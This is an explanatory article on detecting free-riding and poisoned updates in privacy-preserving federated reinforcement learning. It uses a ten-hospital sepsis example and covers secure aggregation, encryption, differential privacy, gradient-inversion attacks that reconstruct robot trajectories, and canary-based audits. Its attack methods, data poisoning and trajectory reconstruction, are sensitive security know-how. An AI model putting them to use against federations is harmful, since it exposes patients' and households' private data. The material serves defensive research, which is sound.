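# Why low-effort and malicious updates are hard to detect in privacy-preserving federated reinforcement learning

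## How a federated reinforcement learning round works and what each privacy guarantee hides

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Federated learning lets several parties train one model together while each keeps its data on its own machines and sends only changes to the model. In federated reinforcement learning, several agents, each acting in its own environment, send updates to a central server, which merges them into one shared decision-making policy. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) names robotics, autonomous driving and networks of connected devices as applications.

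In federated reinforcement learning, the server never receives the agents' recorded experience, so it cannot directly confirm that an agent did the work behind its update or that the records it used are true. An agent may send an update that took little or no effort, or one that damages the policy, and either can resemble an honest agent's update from an unusual environment. Techniques that strengthen privacy also hide the updates themselves.

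### A treatment policy for ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals want a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. No hospital has enough cases to learn a good policy alone, and none may share its patient records. *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) starts from much the same situation, where the number of admission records limits what one hospital can learn and the records are too sensitive to pool.

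Each hospital is one agent. The state is what the hospital knows about a patient at a given hour, such as blood pressure, laboratory values and current medication. The action is the treatment for the next hour, such as doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward is a number that scores the result, positive when the patient improves and strongly negative when the patient dies. A trajectory is the hour-by-hour record of states, actions and rewards for one patient's stay.

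The policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Its parameters $\theta$ are a long list of adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting somewhat less. The hospitals are looking for the $\theta$ that maximizes the expected return summed over all ten of them.

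### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds, and Fang and colleagues divide each round into three steps:

1. The server sends the current parameters $\theta$ to all agents, or to a selection of them.
2. Each agent uses this policy in its own environment, records a batch of $B$ trajectories, computes an update from them and sends it to the server.
3. The server combines the updates and changes the shared policy accordingly.

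In the example, each hospital treats its next $B$ patients as the policy recommends. (A real trial would need clinical safeguards that the example leaves out.) It then computes its update with REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods for improving a policy directly. For hospital $i$ the update is

$$g_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\!\left(a_{i,h}^{k}\mid s_{i,h}^{k}\right)\right]\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\gamma^{h} r_{i,h}^{k} - b\right]$$

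where $k$ numbers the patients, $h$ numbers the hours of a stay, $H$ is the length of the stay, $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor that shrinks later rewards, and $b$ is a constant called the baseline. The first bracket is a direction: moving the parameters that way makes the recorded treatments more likely in the recorded states. The second bracket is a weight, the amount by which the patient's return exceeded the baseline. The formula therefore makes treatments that preceded good results more likely and treatments that preceded bad results less likely, and then averages over the batch.

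Suppose a hospital has only two patients in its batch. The first received medication early and had a return of 8, and the second received it late and had a return of 2. Subtracting a baseline of 5 gives weights of +3 and −3, so the update makes the policy more likely to repeat the first patient's treatment and less likely to repeat the second's.

With plain averaging, the server then computes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} g_i$$

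where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In some systems the agents apply the gradient themselves, perhaps several times, and send back changed parameters. The server can subtract the policy it sent out, so the difference plays the same role.

In each round of federated reinforcement learning, every agent has to gather new trajectories by interacting with its environment, and their distribution shifts whenever the policy changes. Fan and colleagues contrast this with supervised federated learning, where the parties can collect labeled training examples in advance. The choice of actions and the patients' responses are also partly random, so a hospital that honestly repeated the same round would send a different gradient the second time. The server therefore has no fixed dataset or single correct answer to check an update against.

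### Low-effort updates, malicious updates and honest faults

A low-effort update is one made with less local interaction or computation than the protocol requires. A free-rider is an agent that sends such updates to get the shared policy or a payment for taking part. In the simplest case, one of ten hospitals returns the policy unchanged, which is an update of zero. This does limited harm under plain averaging. If the nine other hospitals all send an update of 2 for some parameter, the average is 1.8. The policy still moves in the right direction, but a tenth more slowly, and the free-rider benefits from training on the other hospitals' patients.

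The sender of a malicious update wants to damage the shared policy or steer it toward particular decisions. The simplest way is to alter the recorded rewards. If the hospital with two patients swaps their returns, the weights become −3 and +3, and the update points in exactly the opposite direction with the same length. The hospital has computed the update correctly, but from a false record. Fang and colleagues call corrupting local trajectories data poisoning, and constructing a harmful update directly model poisoning. Model poisoning is at least as powerful. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) observe in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* that, in supervised learning, the data never reach the server, so an attacker can produce the effect of any poisoned data by altering the update itself.

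Researchers disagree about how seriously to take reward tampering. Fang and colleagues leave out attacks on environments and rewards because they consider them often impractical. That is reasonable where the environment is a simulator that the agent cannot change, but a hospital that scores its own patients' outcomes could alter the rewards.

Much of the theory uses the term "Byzantine", from distributed computing, for an agent that may send anything, whether through fault or intent. Fan and colleagues adopt this model because it covers hardware failures in robots, inaccurate clinical records and deliberate attacks. They also allow an agent to be Byzantine in some rounds and honest in others. A free-rider that sends a zero vector fits the definition too, but it wants the shared policy to turn out well, so a filter that looks for damage may miss it.

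Honest work can produce the same updates as low effort or malice. A badly calibrated blood-pressure monitor can distort a gradient much as a falsified record would. If every return in a batch equals the baseline, the second bracket of the REINFORCE formula is zero for every patient, and an honest hospital sends a zero update. *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, attributes differences between agents in federated reinforcement learning mainly to their environments, which can respond differently even when the task is the same, whereas in supervised federated learning the differences typically come from the agents' datasets. An honest hospital may send an update unlike those of the other nine because its patients are older and sicker.

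### Keeping the data local

At the lowest level of privacy, which defines federated learning, trajectories stay where the agents recorded them. The server therefore loses checks that are possible in parallel reinforcement learning, an older arrangement in which agents upload their trajectories. There the server has the policy, states, actions and rewards, so it can use the formula to recompute the update from each trajectory. It can also check whether the recorded actions are plausible under the policy it sent out. Recomputing the update does not prove that the records are true, but it would expose a hospital that had recorded nothing.

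The server cannot replay trajectories that stay local, but it still receives ten separate updates, each labelled with the hospital that sent it. It can measure their lengths and the distances between them. Fan and colleagues propose a filter that does this and discards gradients that lie too far from most of the others. The server can also leave one hospital out, average the remaining nine updates and see what difference the tenth made. In Fan and colleagues' system, the server also samples trajectories in its own copy of the environment. A server that coordinates hospitals would need a simulator to do this because it has no patients.

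Keeping data local does not fully protect it, because an update can reveal something about the trajectories used to compute it. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) explains that the system also has to combine updates without anyone reading them individually, and that the combined result can still encode one person's data unless the training method is differentially private.

### Secure aggregation

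Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the agents' updates. The averaging step needs only that sum, so the protocol doesn't change the shared policy. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known version, designed for mobile phones. Each pair of agents agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One agent adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the total.

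The arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a fixed $R$, so results wrap around like the hours on a clock. Suppose $R = 100$ and hospitals 1, 2 and 3 have single-number updates of 5, 7 and 12. Hospitals 1 and 2 share the mask 40, hospitals 1 and 3 share 75, and hospitals 2 and 3 share 18. In each pair, the lower-numbered hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

| Hospital | Update | Calculation | Message to the server |
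|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 + 40 + 75 = 120 | 20 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 − 40 + 18 = −15 | 85 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 − 75 − 18 = −81 | 19 |
| Sum | 24 | | 124, which wraps to 24 |

Suppose instead that hospital 1 did no work and sent an update of 0, while hospital 3 had an update of 17. If the mask between them had been 80 instead of 75, the three messages would again have been 20, 85 and 19. Since the hospitals draw every mask uniformly at random, the two cases are equally compatible with what the server received. Bonawitz and colleagues state a general lemma that the masked values look uniformly random except that their sum is correct. The lemma treats an update as a list of numbers, however an agent produced it, so it applies to policy gradients as well as to the language models for which they built the protocol.

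Agents sometimes lose their connection. If hospital 3 vanishes after agreeing on its masks, the other two messages add up to 5 (105, wrapped), but their true sum is 12. The difference comes from the uncancelled masks, 75 + 18 = 93. To allow for this, each agent generates its masks from a secret key and gives every other agent a share of that key. If enough agents remain, they can hand over their shares so that the server can reconstruct the missing masks and remove them. But hospital 3 may only have been slow. If its message of 19 arrives after the server has learned its masks, the server can compute 19 + 93 and recover hospital 3's private value, 12 (112, wrapped). Each agent therefore also adds a random mask of its own. For any given agent, the others release either the shares that remove its pairwise masks or those that remove its own mask, never both.

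The protection is practical for large models. Bonawitz and colleagues report that, for about a thousand users and updates of about a million numbers, it requires 1.73 times as much communication as sending the updates unprotected. Ten hospitals form only 45 pairs, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents. *DisAgg* (2026) describes how a later protocol, SecAgg+, lets each agent exchange masks with only a few neighbors.

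The server still learns which agents took part and which dropped out, but it cannot compare their updates or recompute the average without one hospital, at least within a single round. The protocol hides a harmful update as thoroughly as an honest one. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that in supervised learning, an attacker can submit any erroneous parameters, and that the attack is hard to detect by testing the combined model because the server may have no validation data of its own.

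### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the notation of *A Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Method for Heterogeneous Clients* (2025),

$$\mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{Enc}(m_1)\oplus \mathrm{Enc}(m_2)\big)\approx m_1+m_2$$

where Enc and Dec are encryption and decryption and $\oplus$ is an operation on the encrypted values. The relation is approximate because the scheme in question, CKKS, works on rounded real numbers, which suits gradients. Each hospital encrypts its update, the server adds the ten encrypted updates, and someone with the key decrypts the total.

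The server's access to the updates depends on who holds the decryption key. If the server held it alone, it could decrypt every update separately. In *SecureDrive-FL* (2026), a system for monitoring drivers, the server adds the encrypted updates and the agents decrypt the sum. If all agents share one key, a single agent that colludes with the server can expose the other agents' updates. Threshold encryption avoids this by splitting the key so that several parties must cooperate to decrypt.

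Encryption of this kind takes far more computation than masking. *Flamingo* (2023), a secure aggregation protocol, describes threshold encryption as very computationally demanding for the long vectors of federated learning, while masking only requires the server to add numbers, as it would without any privacy. Designers often respond by encrypting only part of each update. *SelectiveShield* (2025) calls encrypting all parameters impractical at large scale, and *SecureDrive-FL* encrypts the larger components and sends the smaller ones unencrypted. The server can still compare agents on the unencrypted part, but by design that part contains the least information. Naseri and colleagues note that the server cannot detect anomalies in an update that is fully encrypted.

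### Differential privacy

Masks and encryption hide the individual updates but leave the total exact, and every agent receives a policy built from that total. Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from a result, whatever else they know. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a way to quantify the privacy risk to people whose data is in a dataset.

Rio, Barlier and Colin (2025), in *Differentially Private Policy Gradient*, give the usual definition. A randomized procedure $h$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $E$ of possible outputs,

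$$P[h(D)\in E]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P[h(D')\in E]+\delta .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, including a given patient's record can make any outcome at most about 1.65 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy.

The "one record" in this definition is the protected unit. Rio and colleagues, who study a single learner rather than a federation, protect one trajectory, which in the example is one patient's stay. A system can instead protect an agent's whole update, so that an observer of the final policy can hardly tell whether a hospital took part at all. The choice affects how quickly the privacy guarantee weakens, because in the simplest accounting the $\varepsilon$ values of successive releases add up. Rio and colleagues use each trajectory for one policy update and then discard it, so a patient is exposed only once, while a hospital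 that takes part in every round is exposed in every round.

Training methods reach the guarantee in two steps. The first, clipping, puts a ceiling on what one protected unit can contribute. A gradient $g$ longer than a chosen limit $S$ shrinks to length $S$, and a shorter one stays as it is:

$$\bar g = \frac{g}{\max(1,\ \lVert g\rVert / S)} .$$

The second step adds noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to every coordinate. For a single release with $\varepsilon$ below 1, a standard deviation of $S\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$ is enough. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this is about $9.7\,S$.

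Suppose that a hospital clips the gradients of 100 trajectories, adds them up, adds this noise and divides by 100. The noise in each coordinate is then about $0.097\,S$. For a policy with 10,000 parameters, the noise vector has a length of about $9.7\,S$, while the average of the clipped gradients cannot be longer than $S$. Larger batches, smaller policies and a larger $\varepsilon$ all reduce the noise relative to the gradient. Rio and colleagues report only a limited loss of performance at privacy budgets they consider realistic.

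Detection depends heavily on who adds the noise. In central differential privacy, the agents send plain updates, and the server clips them, adds them up and adds noise to the result. Naseri and colleagues point out that the agents must then trust the server with their updates and trust it to add the noise. The server can still inspect everything it could without the noise, which protects the hospitals only from people who see the finished policy.

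In local differential privacy, each agent adds noise to its update before sending it, so the server receives ten separate noisy updates. This removes the need to trust the server but reduces accuracy. At the same $\varepsilon$ and with the same protected unit, the total noise in the sum has a standard deviation about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) that of the noise a trusted server would have added.

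*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes a compromise, distributed differential privacy, which recovers some of that accuracy. Each agent adds a small share of the noise to its update, and secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum, which contains the full amount of noise. The agents must also clip their own updates, since the server has no individual updates to clip. The server therefore can't inspect a hospital's update to check whether it exceeded the clipping limit or lacks noise. A hospital that skips the noise also weakens the privacy of the other nine.

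These combinations are still new to reinforcement learning. *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Hafeez, Mulkana et al., 2025) proposes a framework for hospitals that combines secure aggregation, homomorphic encryption and differential privacy. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) develops federated methods without formal privacy guarantees and leaves connecting the two to future work. Most measurements of these tools come from supervised learning.

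### What the server receives at each level

The table assumes that encryption covers the whole update and that agents correctly perform any clipping and noise addition. "Contribution" means the difference one agent's update makes to the shared policy in a given round.

| Arrangement | What the server receives | Can it replay trajectories? | Can it compare individual updates? | Can it measure one agent's contribution? |
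|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents upload trajectories (not federated) | All trajectories | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data stay local | Each agent's exact update | No | Yes | Yes |
| Secure aggregation | The exact sum and the list of participants | No | No | No |
| Homomorphic encryption, key held by the agents | Encrypted updates; the sum only if the agents reveal it | No | No | No |
| Differential privacy, noise from the server | Each agent's exact update | No | Yes | Yes |
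| Differential privacy, noise from each agent | Each agent's noisy update | No | Only through the noise | Only through the noise |
| Noise from each agent plus secure aggregation | A noisy sum and the list of participants | No | No | No |

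## What a shared policy update reveals about private trajectories

Even when trajectories stay local, the server receives each agent's exact update and has the policy and formula that produced it. Someone with access to the server can use these to try to reconstruct the agent's states and actions, a technique called gradient inversion. They guess a state and an action, compute the gradient that the guess would produce, and adjust the guess until that gradient matches the one the agent sent. The agents can't detect this because the observer follows the protocol and only examines the updates that arrive.

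Research on such leaks in deep reinforcement learning began with finished policies. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, trained navigation agents on small grid maps that resembled floor plans, then recovered 95.83% of the maps on average by querying the finished policies. One agent kept following its old route after the researchers removed every obstacle, which suggests that it memorized the map. Hiding the updates does not prevent this leak, because every agent in a federation receives the finished policy.

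Li, Ding and Zhao (2023), in *Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots*, studied gradients rather than policies. They simulated a robot with color and depth cameras. Using the gradient from one step at a time, they identified the robot's action correctly in all 240 samples and reconstructed many recognizable images of rooms, both for REINFORCE and for DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action. However, they used freshly initialized networks and kept the batches very small because larger ones degraded the reconstructed images.

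### Reconstructing a robot's path through a home

In *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning*, Bhujel, Shi and colleagues (2026) reconstructed whole sequences. An embodied agent is a robot that perceives its surroundings through sensors. In this study, a simulated robot had to reach a target point in a furnished home using camera images of 84 by 84 pixels. It could move ahead, turn left or right, and look up or down.

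The observer in this study is the server, which receives a separate gradient for every step, in order. It has access to the network, its current parameters and the learning rule. It also has trajectories from other homes and can use them to train a model that translates gradients into images and actions. The study used 108 simulated homes for training and held out 12 for testing. Training took about 11 hours on six high-end graphics processors, and reconstruction then took under five milliseconds per image.

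The method, TRACE, recovered every action in the unseen homes. Its reconstructed images had a mean squared error of 0.014 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so a typical pixel was off by about 12% of the full range. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality where higher is better, was 18.8 decibels. Each image is rough, but an ordered series of them, together with the exact actions, can show the layout of a home and where the robot lingered.

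The perfect score on actions follows from simple arithmetic. A policy network usually ends in a layer that gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities. For each action $k$, the observer can add up the entries of one step's gradient that belong to that action's score. With the signs used for REINFORCE above, the total is

$$\sigma_k = A\,c\,\big(\mathbf{1}[k=a]-\pi_k\big)$$

where $a$ is the action taken, $\mathbf{1}[k=a]$ is 1 for that action and 0 for the others, $\pi_k$ is the probability that the policy gave to action $k$, and $c$ is a positive number that depends on the state. $A$ is the advantage, the amount by which the result beat expectations.

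Suppose a hospital chooses among three treatments with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and gives the second. With $A = 3$ and $c = 1$, the totals are −1.5, +2.1 and −0.6. With $A = -3$, all signs flip. In both cases the total for the chosen treatment is furthest from zero and has the opposite sign from the other two. Bhujel and colleagues prove that this rule is exact for three or more actions, as long as the advantage is not zero, no action has probability 1 and any bonus for varied behavior is small.

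Encrypting only some layers of the network does not remove the leak and may leave a good deal exposed. Bhujel and colleagues recovered 99.6% of the actions from the gradients of the output layers alone, although the recovered images were much worse. The gradients of the image-processing layers alone revealed nearly as much as the whole gradient.

### Why a sequence reveals more than a single image

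The simulated robot moves 25 centimeters or turns 15 degrees at a time, so consecutive images share most of their content. A wall that is unclear from one gradient may be clear from the previous one. If $s_t$ is the image at step $t$, $g_t$ is its gradient and $H$ is entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty, the gain from earlier steps is

$$\Delta I_t = H(s_t \mid g_t) - H(s_t \mid g_1,\dots,g_t) \;\ge\; 0 .$$

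The gain from seeing earlier gradients cannot be negative, because an ideal observer can ignore anything unhelpful. Under simplified assumptions, it equals the information earlier gradients carry about the current image, minus the information they share with the current gradient. The algorithms in the experiments do not meet those assumptions, so the size of the gain in practice has to be measured.

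With a smaller version of TRACE, quality rose from 12.9 decibels for single steps to 18.7 for sequences of eight. With PPO, one of the two learning algorithms, it reached 20.3 decibels at 64 steps, while with A2C, the other, it stopped improving after eight. The increase from one step to eight overstates the value of context, though, because an earlier method that treats every gradient separately reached 16.8 decibels on the same task. The full version of TRACE scored about 2 decibels higher than that method and reduced the squared error by roughly 40%.

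### Which defenses worked, and what they cost

Bhujel and colleagues then altered the gradients before the observer saw them. The table gives their results for PPO. Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and shapes of two images, and identical images score 1. Random guessing would get about 20% of the actions right.

| Defense | Structural similarity | Actions recovered |
|---|---|---|
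| None | 0.63 | 99.9% |
| Keep only 10% of the gradient's entries | 0.62 | 99.9% |
| Round each entry to 8 bits | 0.62 | 99.9% |
| Add noise with standard deviation 0.01 | 0.60 | 94.9% |
| Add noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.44 | 59.9% |
| Round each entry to 4 bits | 0.42 | 37.9% |
| Differentially private training, $\varepsilon = 10$ | 0.35 | 21.4% |
| Differentially private training, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 0.35 | 17.6% |

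The light defenses, which engineers often use to save bandwidth, gave almost no protection. Coarse rounding may work less well than the results suggest, because the researchers trained their model on unaltered gradients and did not retrain it for each defense. They also did not measure whether the robot could still learn to navigate.

*Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) measured how noise affects both privacy and learning when three agents share gradients of a value function, a network that predicts future reward. On a simulated hopping robot, noise with a variance of 0.00001 left the policy with a return of 95.5 and allowed the observer to recover 81% of the actions. With a variance of 0.01, the observer recovered only 10%, but the return fell to 35. Two other simulated robots also lost more than half of their return at that level. The noise was not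 tuned to a particular $\varepsilon$, so these figures do not show how much return would be lost under a formal guarantee. They show that, in small federations, noise strong enough to prevent most reconstruction can also remove more than half of the policy's return.

### How far the results carry over to ordinary updates

A server can reconstruct far more from one gradient per step than from the single update in the hospital example, which combines 7,200 steps (100 patients who each stay 72 hours). In experiments by He and Anle, reconstruction of screens from the video game Pong often failed once a gradient combined more than three steps. For the hopping robot, whose state is a short list of numbers, the reconstruction error grew about 250-fold between one step and ten but remained small.

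Bhujel and colleagues averaged groups of four and eight consecutive gradients. After being retrained for these averages, their model could still roughly reconstruct the last image in each group, at 17.0 decibels for groups of four and 16.0 for groups of eight. It could no longer match actions to steps, but it could still estimate the proportions of the five actions. Its error was lower than that of guessing equal shares, by 31% for groups of four and 12% for groups of eight. They did not test secure aggregation or agents that train for several passes before reporting.

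Research on supervised learning also suggests that reconstruction has limits. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) concludes that reconstructing images by repeatedly adjusting a guess is improbable with modern, well-optimized image models, even when an update contains a single image. Two versions of that method also did poorly in the robot experiments, reaching only 5.5 and 8.7 decibels with PPO. TRACE did better because it had learned from other homes what gradients usually look like. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) argues that agents can often detect a server that manipulates the shared model to provoke revealing updates, but this doesn't protect them from a server that only observes.

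The experiments therefore show a serious leak for single steps and small batches, and a weaker one for modest averages. No attack of this kind has been demonstrated on large batches, but there is no guarantee that they are safe. An observer may also seek less than a full reconstruction, such as whether a given record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines that question for the trajectories used to train a policy, both individually and in groups. These risks are why federations add secure aggregation or differential privacy rather than rely on local storage alone.

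### FRIDA: privacy attacks as an audit

If an update contains traces of the data behind it, a server can also look for those traces to check whether the agent did any training. *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) introduces four tests for free-riders based on this idea. Other detectors mostly look for unusual statistics in an update, such as its length, which a free-rider can imitate. All the *FRIDA* experiments used supervised image classification.

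Two of the tests use membership inference, a way of inferring whether a model has trained on a particular example. In each round, the server sends every agent the same 100 labeled images, called canaries, to train on along with its own data. The loss test measures the error of each agent's returned model on the canaries. An honest agent's error should be low because it has just trained on them. The cosine test measures how closely an agent's update aligns with the gradients of individual images. In a very large network, the gradients of different images are almost at right angles to each other, so an update should point slightly toward an image's gradient only if the agent trained on that image. The server compares the update's alignment with the canaries to its alignment with images it did not send, and flags the agent if it finds no significant difference.

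The other two tests use property inference, which estimates a feature of a whole dataset. The gradient of the last layer reveals roughly what share of an agent's images belongs to each class, for much the same reason it reveals a robot's actions. The consistency test checks whether this estimate changes from round to round by about as much as it does for other agents. The diversity test checks whether the estimate closely matches a blend of the federation's average class shares and equal shares. A close match is suspicious, because a fake update built from old shared models and random noise isn't based on any local data that would move the estimate away from such a blend.

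The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 small photographs, sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively. One or two of the eight agents were free-riders with no data, and the others had 4,000 images each. Each test received an F1 score, with a maximum of 1, which combines the share of flagged agents that are really free-riders with the share of free-riders that the test flags.

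When every agent had similar data and one was a free-rider of the stealthiest type, the four tests scored between 0.84 and 0.94 on CIFAR-10. Checking only the length of the update scored 0.86, so the tests had little advantage there. On CIFAR-100 the tests scored between 0.92 and 0.98, while the length check dropped to 0.60. When agents had very different mixes of classes, the loss test fell to 0.30 on CIFAR-10 and 0.46 on CIFAR-100, while the diversity test scored 0.66 and 1.00, respectively. In a federation of 100 agents with similar data, including ten free-riders, the cosine test scored at least 0.91 against all three types of fake update.

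These scores depend on free-riders being present. Three of the tests flag any agent whose score lies more than one standard deviation from the group's average. If all agents were honest and their scores followed a bell curve, that rule would flag about a third of them each round.

Recasens and colleagues also had the honest agents add noise to their training to provide local differential privacy. The table shows F1 scores for one free-rider of the stealthiest type among eight agents with similar data. The first row is only a rough baseline because it comes from the CIFAR-10 experiment above, which used different training settings.

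| Privacy level | Loss test | Cosine test | Consistency test | Diversity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| $\varepsilon = 9$ | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| $\varepsilon = 4$ | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| $\varepsilon = 2$ | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.88 |

The cosine test had become no more useful than flagging all eight agents, which would score 0.22. The noise had probably hidden the canaries' traces in honest updates too. The diversity test still worked here, but it scored between 0.16 and 0.39 against another type of fake update. The free-rider added no privacy noise, which may have made it easier to tell apart. None of the four tests works on a sum from secure aggregation, because they need individual updates.

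### Does an audit have to expose the data?

The attacker and the auditor both rely on the mark that real data leave on an update. FRIDA's canary tests work better when that mark is stronger. Against one type of free-rider, increasing the training on canaries from one pass to five raised the loss test's score from 0.60 to 0.99. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) combines the sums from many rounds with different participants, again in supervised learning. It uses one method to infer both which agents hold a particular record and which agents are sabotaging the model, and it calls the first a negative result and the second a positive one.

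Reading updates closely exposes honest agents' data without proving that anyone's data are real. He and Anle point out that different experiences can produce the same gradient. Their value function learns from the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, so a reward of 2 followed by a state worth 5 has the same effect as a reward of 4 followed by a state worth 3, if later rewards count in full. They had to add outside knowledge about plausible states to choose between such candidates. An auditor faces a harder problem, because a dishonest agent can invent a plausible trajectory and compute a correct gradient from it.

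An auditor can also learn something useful without learning much about private data. The canaries belong to the server, so finding their traces reveals no agent's records. The cosine test uses only about 200 similarity values per agent, while the network in the main experiments has 62 million parameters. A system that released only those values, or only the test's result, would expose far less than one that released the update. Cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether a check passed are designed to limit exposure in this way.

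However, the canary tests give only limited evidence that an agent trained on its private data. Recasens and colleagues tried a free-rider that trained only on the canaries, and it passed the cosine test but failed the loss test. To confirm training on private data, a test has to measure something that depends on those data, so it reveals that information about them. The property tests reveal an agent's mix of classes. For a hospital, the equivalent might be the share of patients who received each treatment, which could be sensitive but is much less so than a patient's record. Noise that hides one record among 4,000 can leave such a share readable, which helps explain why the property tests withstood noise better than the canary tests.

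Recasens and colleagues also suggest dividing the work between two servers, one that holds the agents' identities and one that receives their updates. This protects identities only if the servers do not collude, and the updates remain open to inversion. An image of a living room recovered this way may identify its owner even without a name attached.

In reinforcement learning, a server could use simulated patients as canaries and ask each hospital to include them in its update. Property tests would be harder to adapt because the mix of actions depends heavily on the shared policy, which free-riders also receive, and changes as the policy improves. An auditor would instead need to look at the states an agent encountered, which are often the data that most need to stay private.

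## What can be proved about detection once updates are summed or noised

FRIDA's tests fail on summed updates, and most of them weaken under noise, but a different test might do better. Experiments alone cannot rule that out, so establishing a limit on detection requires a proof that covers every possible test.

These proofs treat detection as a hypothesis test between two possibilities, that a hospital sent an honest update or that it sent a fake one. A detector is any rule that uses what the server received to decide whether to flag the hospital. Its false positive rate is the probability that it flags the hospital when the update is honest, and its detection rate is the probability that it flags the hospital when the update is fake. A detector that flags 5% of hospitals at random would have 5% for both rates, so a useful detector needs a detection rate well above its false positive rate.

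The proofs come from cryptography, statistics and supervised learning. The main results on sums and on differential privacy also apply to reinforcement learning because they hold for any list of numbers.

### Equal sums give the server equal evidence

Suppose three hospitals send single-number updates through secure aggregation. In one case, the updates are 4, 5 and 3, all honest, and they add up to 12. In the other, hospital 3 did no work and the updates are 6, 6 and 0, which also add up to 12.

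By the lemma of Bonawitz and colleagues, the distribution of the three masked messages depends on the updates only through their sum, so it is the same in both cases. If $F$ is the set of messages that lead a detector to flag hospital 3, then

$$P[\text{messages}\in F \mid 4,5,3] \;=\; P[\text{messages}\in F \mid 6,6,0].$$

The left side is the false positive rate and the right side is the detection rate. Since they are equal for every $F$, no detector can tell these two cases apart better than random flagging.

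In practice, agents generate their masks from short secret keys, so the masks look random only to computers with realistic limits. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore prove the guarantee for the whole protocol using a simulator, a program that is given the sum and the list of dropouts but no individual update. The simulator produces a fake record of the protocol that no feasible computation can distinguish from a real one. A detector that could find the free-rider in the real record would also find it in the simulated one, which contains no information about which agent sent which update.

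The server may still notice that something is wrong. Suppose it knows that honest updates average 5, with a standard deviation of 1. Three honest updates should then total about 15, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, so a total of 10 strongly suggests that one is missing. But (0, 5, 5), (5, 0, 5) and (5, 5, 0) all total 10, so if the three hospitals seemed equally reliable beforehand, the server has a one in three chance of naming the hospital responsible.

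Even this weaker form of detection becomes less reliable as the federation grows. One missing update lowers the total by a fixed amount on average, while the standard deviation of the total among honest agents grows with the square root of their number. With 1,000 agents whose updates have a standard deviation equal to their average, a missing update lowers the total by only about 3% of the total's standard deviation. Bonawitz and colleagues expect the server to recognize an obviously malformed result and repeat the round with other agents. They warn, however, that an agent could, for example, double its values without anyone noticing.

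### What breaks the equal-sums argument

The argument applies to a single round in which the server has no side information to distinguish the two cases. If admission records show that hospital 3 treated no sepsis patients that week, for example, the server has good reason to doubt any update from it. That evidence comes from outside the protocol, and seeing the sum does not change the relative likelihood of two cases with the same total.

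The argument also fails if agents collude with the server. If hospitals 1 and 2 tell the server that they each sent 6, it can subtract 12 from the total and conclude that hospital 3 sent 0. Bonawitz and colleagues prove that a server working with some of the agents learns only those agents' updates and the sum of the others, as long as the group is too small to unlock the masks. With their settings for ten hospitals, up to three can collude with the server and the sum of the others still combines at least four updates.

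Honest hospitals could use the same method to help an investigation by disclosing their own updates, but the server would have to trust what they disclosed. If the true updates were 4, 5 and 3, and hospital 1 claimed to have sent 7 while hospital 2 reported truthfully, honest hospital 3 would appear to have sent 0.

When membership changes between rounds, the server can subtract one sum from another without anyone's help. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three agents in one round and two of them in the next. With the hospitals' numbers, the first sum is 12 in both cases. If hospital 3 then sits out and the others send the same updates again, the second sum is 9 in the honest case and 12 in the other. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives hospital 3's update.

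If $N$ agents' updates stay constant, each round gives the server one equation in $N$ unknowns, so about $N$ sufficiently different rounds are enough to solve for every update. So et al. prove that the probability of recovering every update after $N$ rounds approaches 1 exponentially fast as $N$ grows, provided that the server picks agents at random and the share it picks is not close to 0 or 1.

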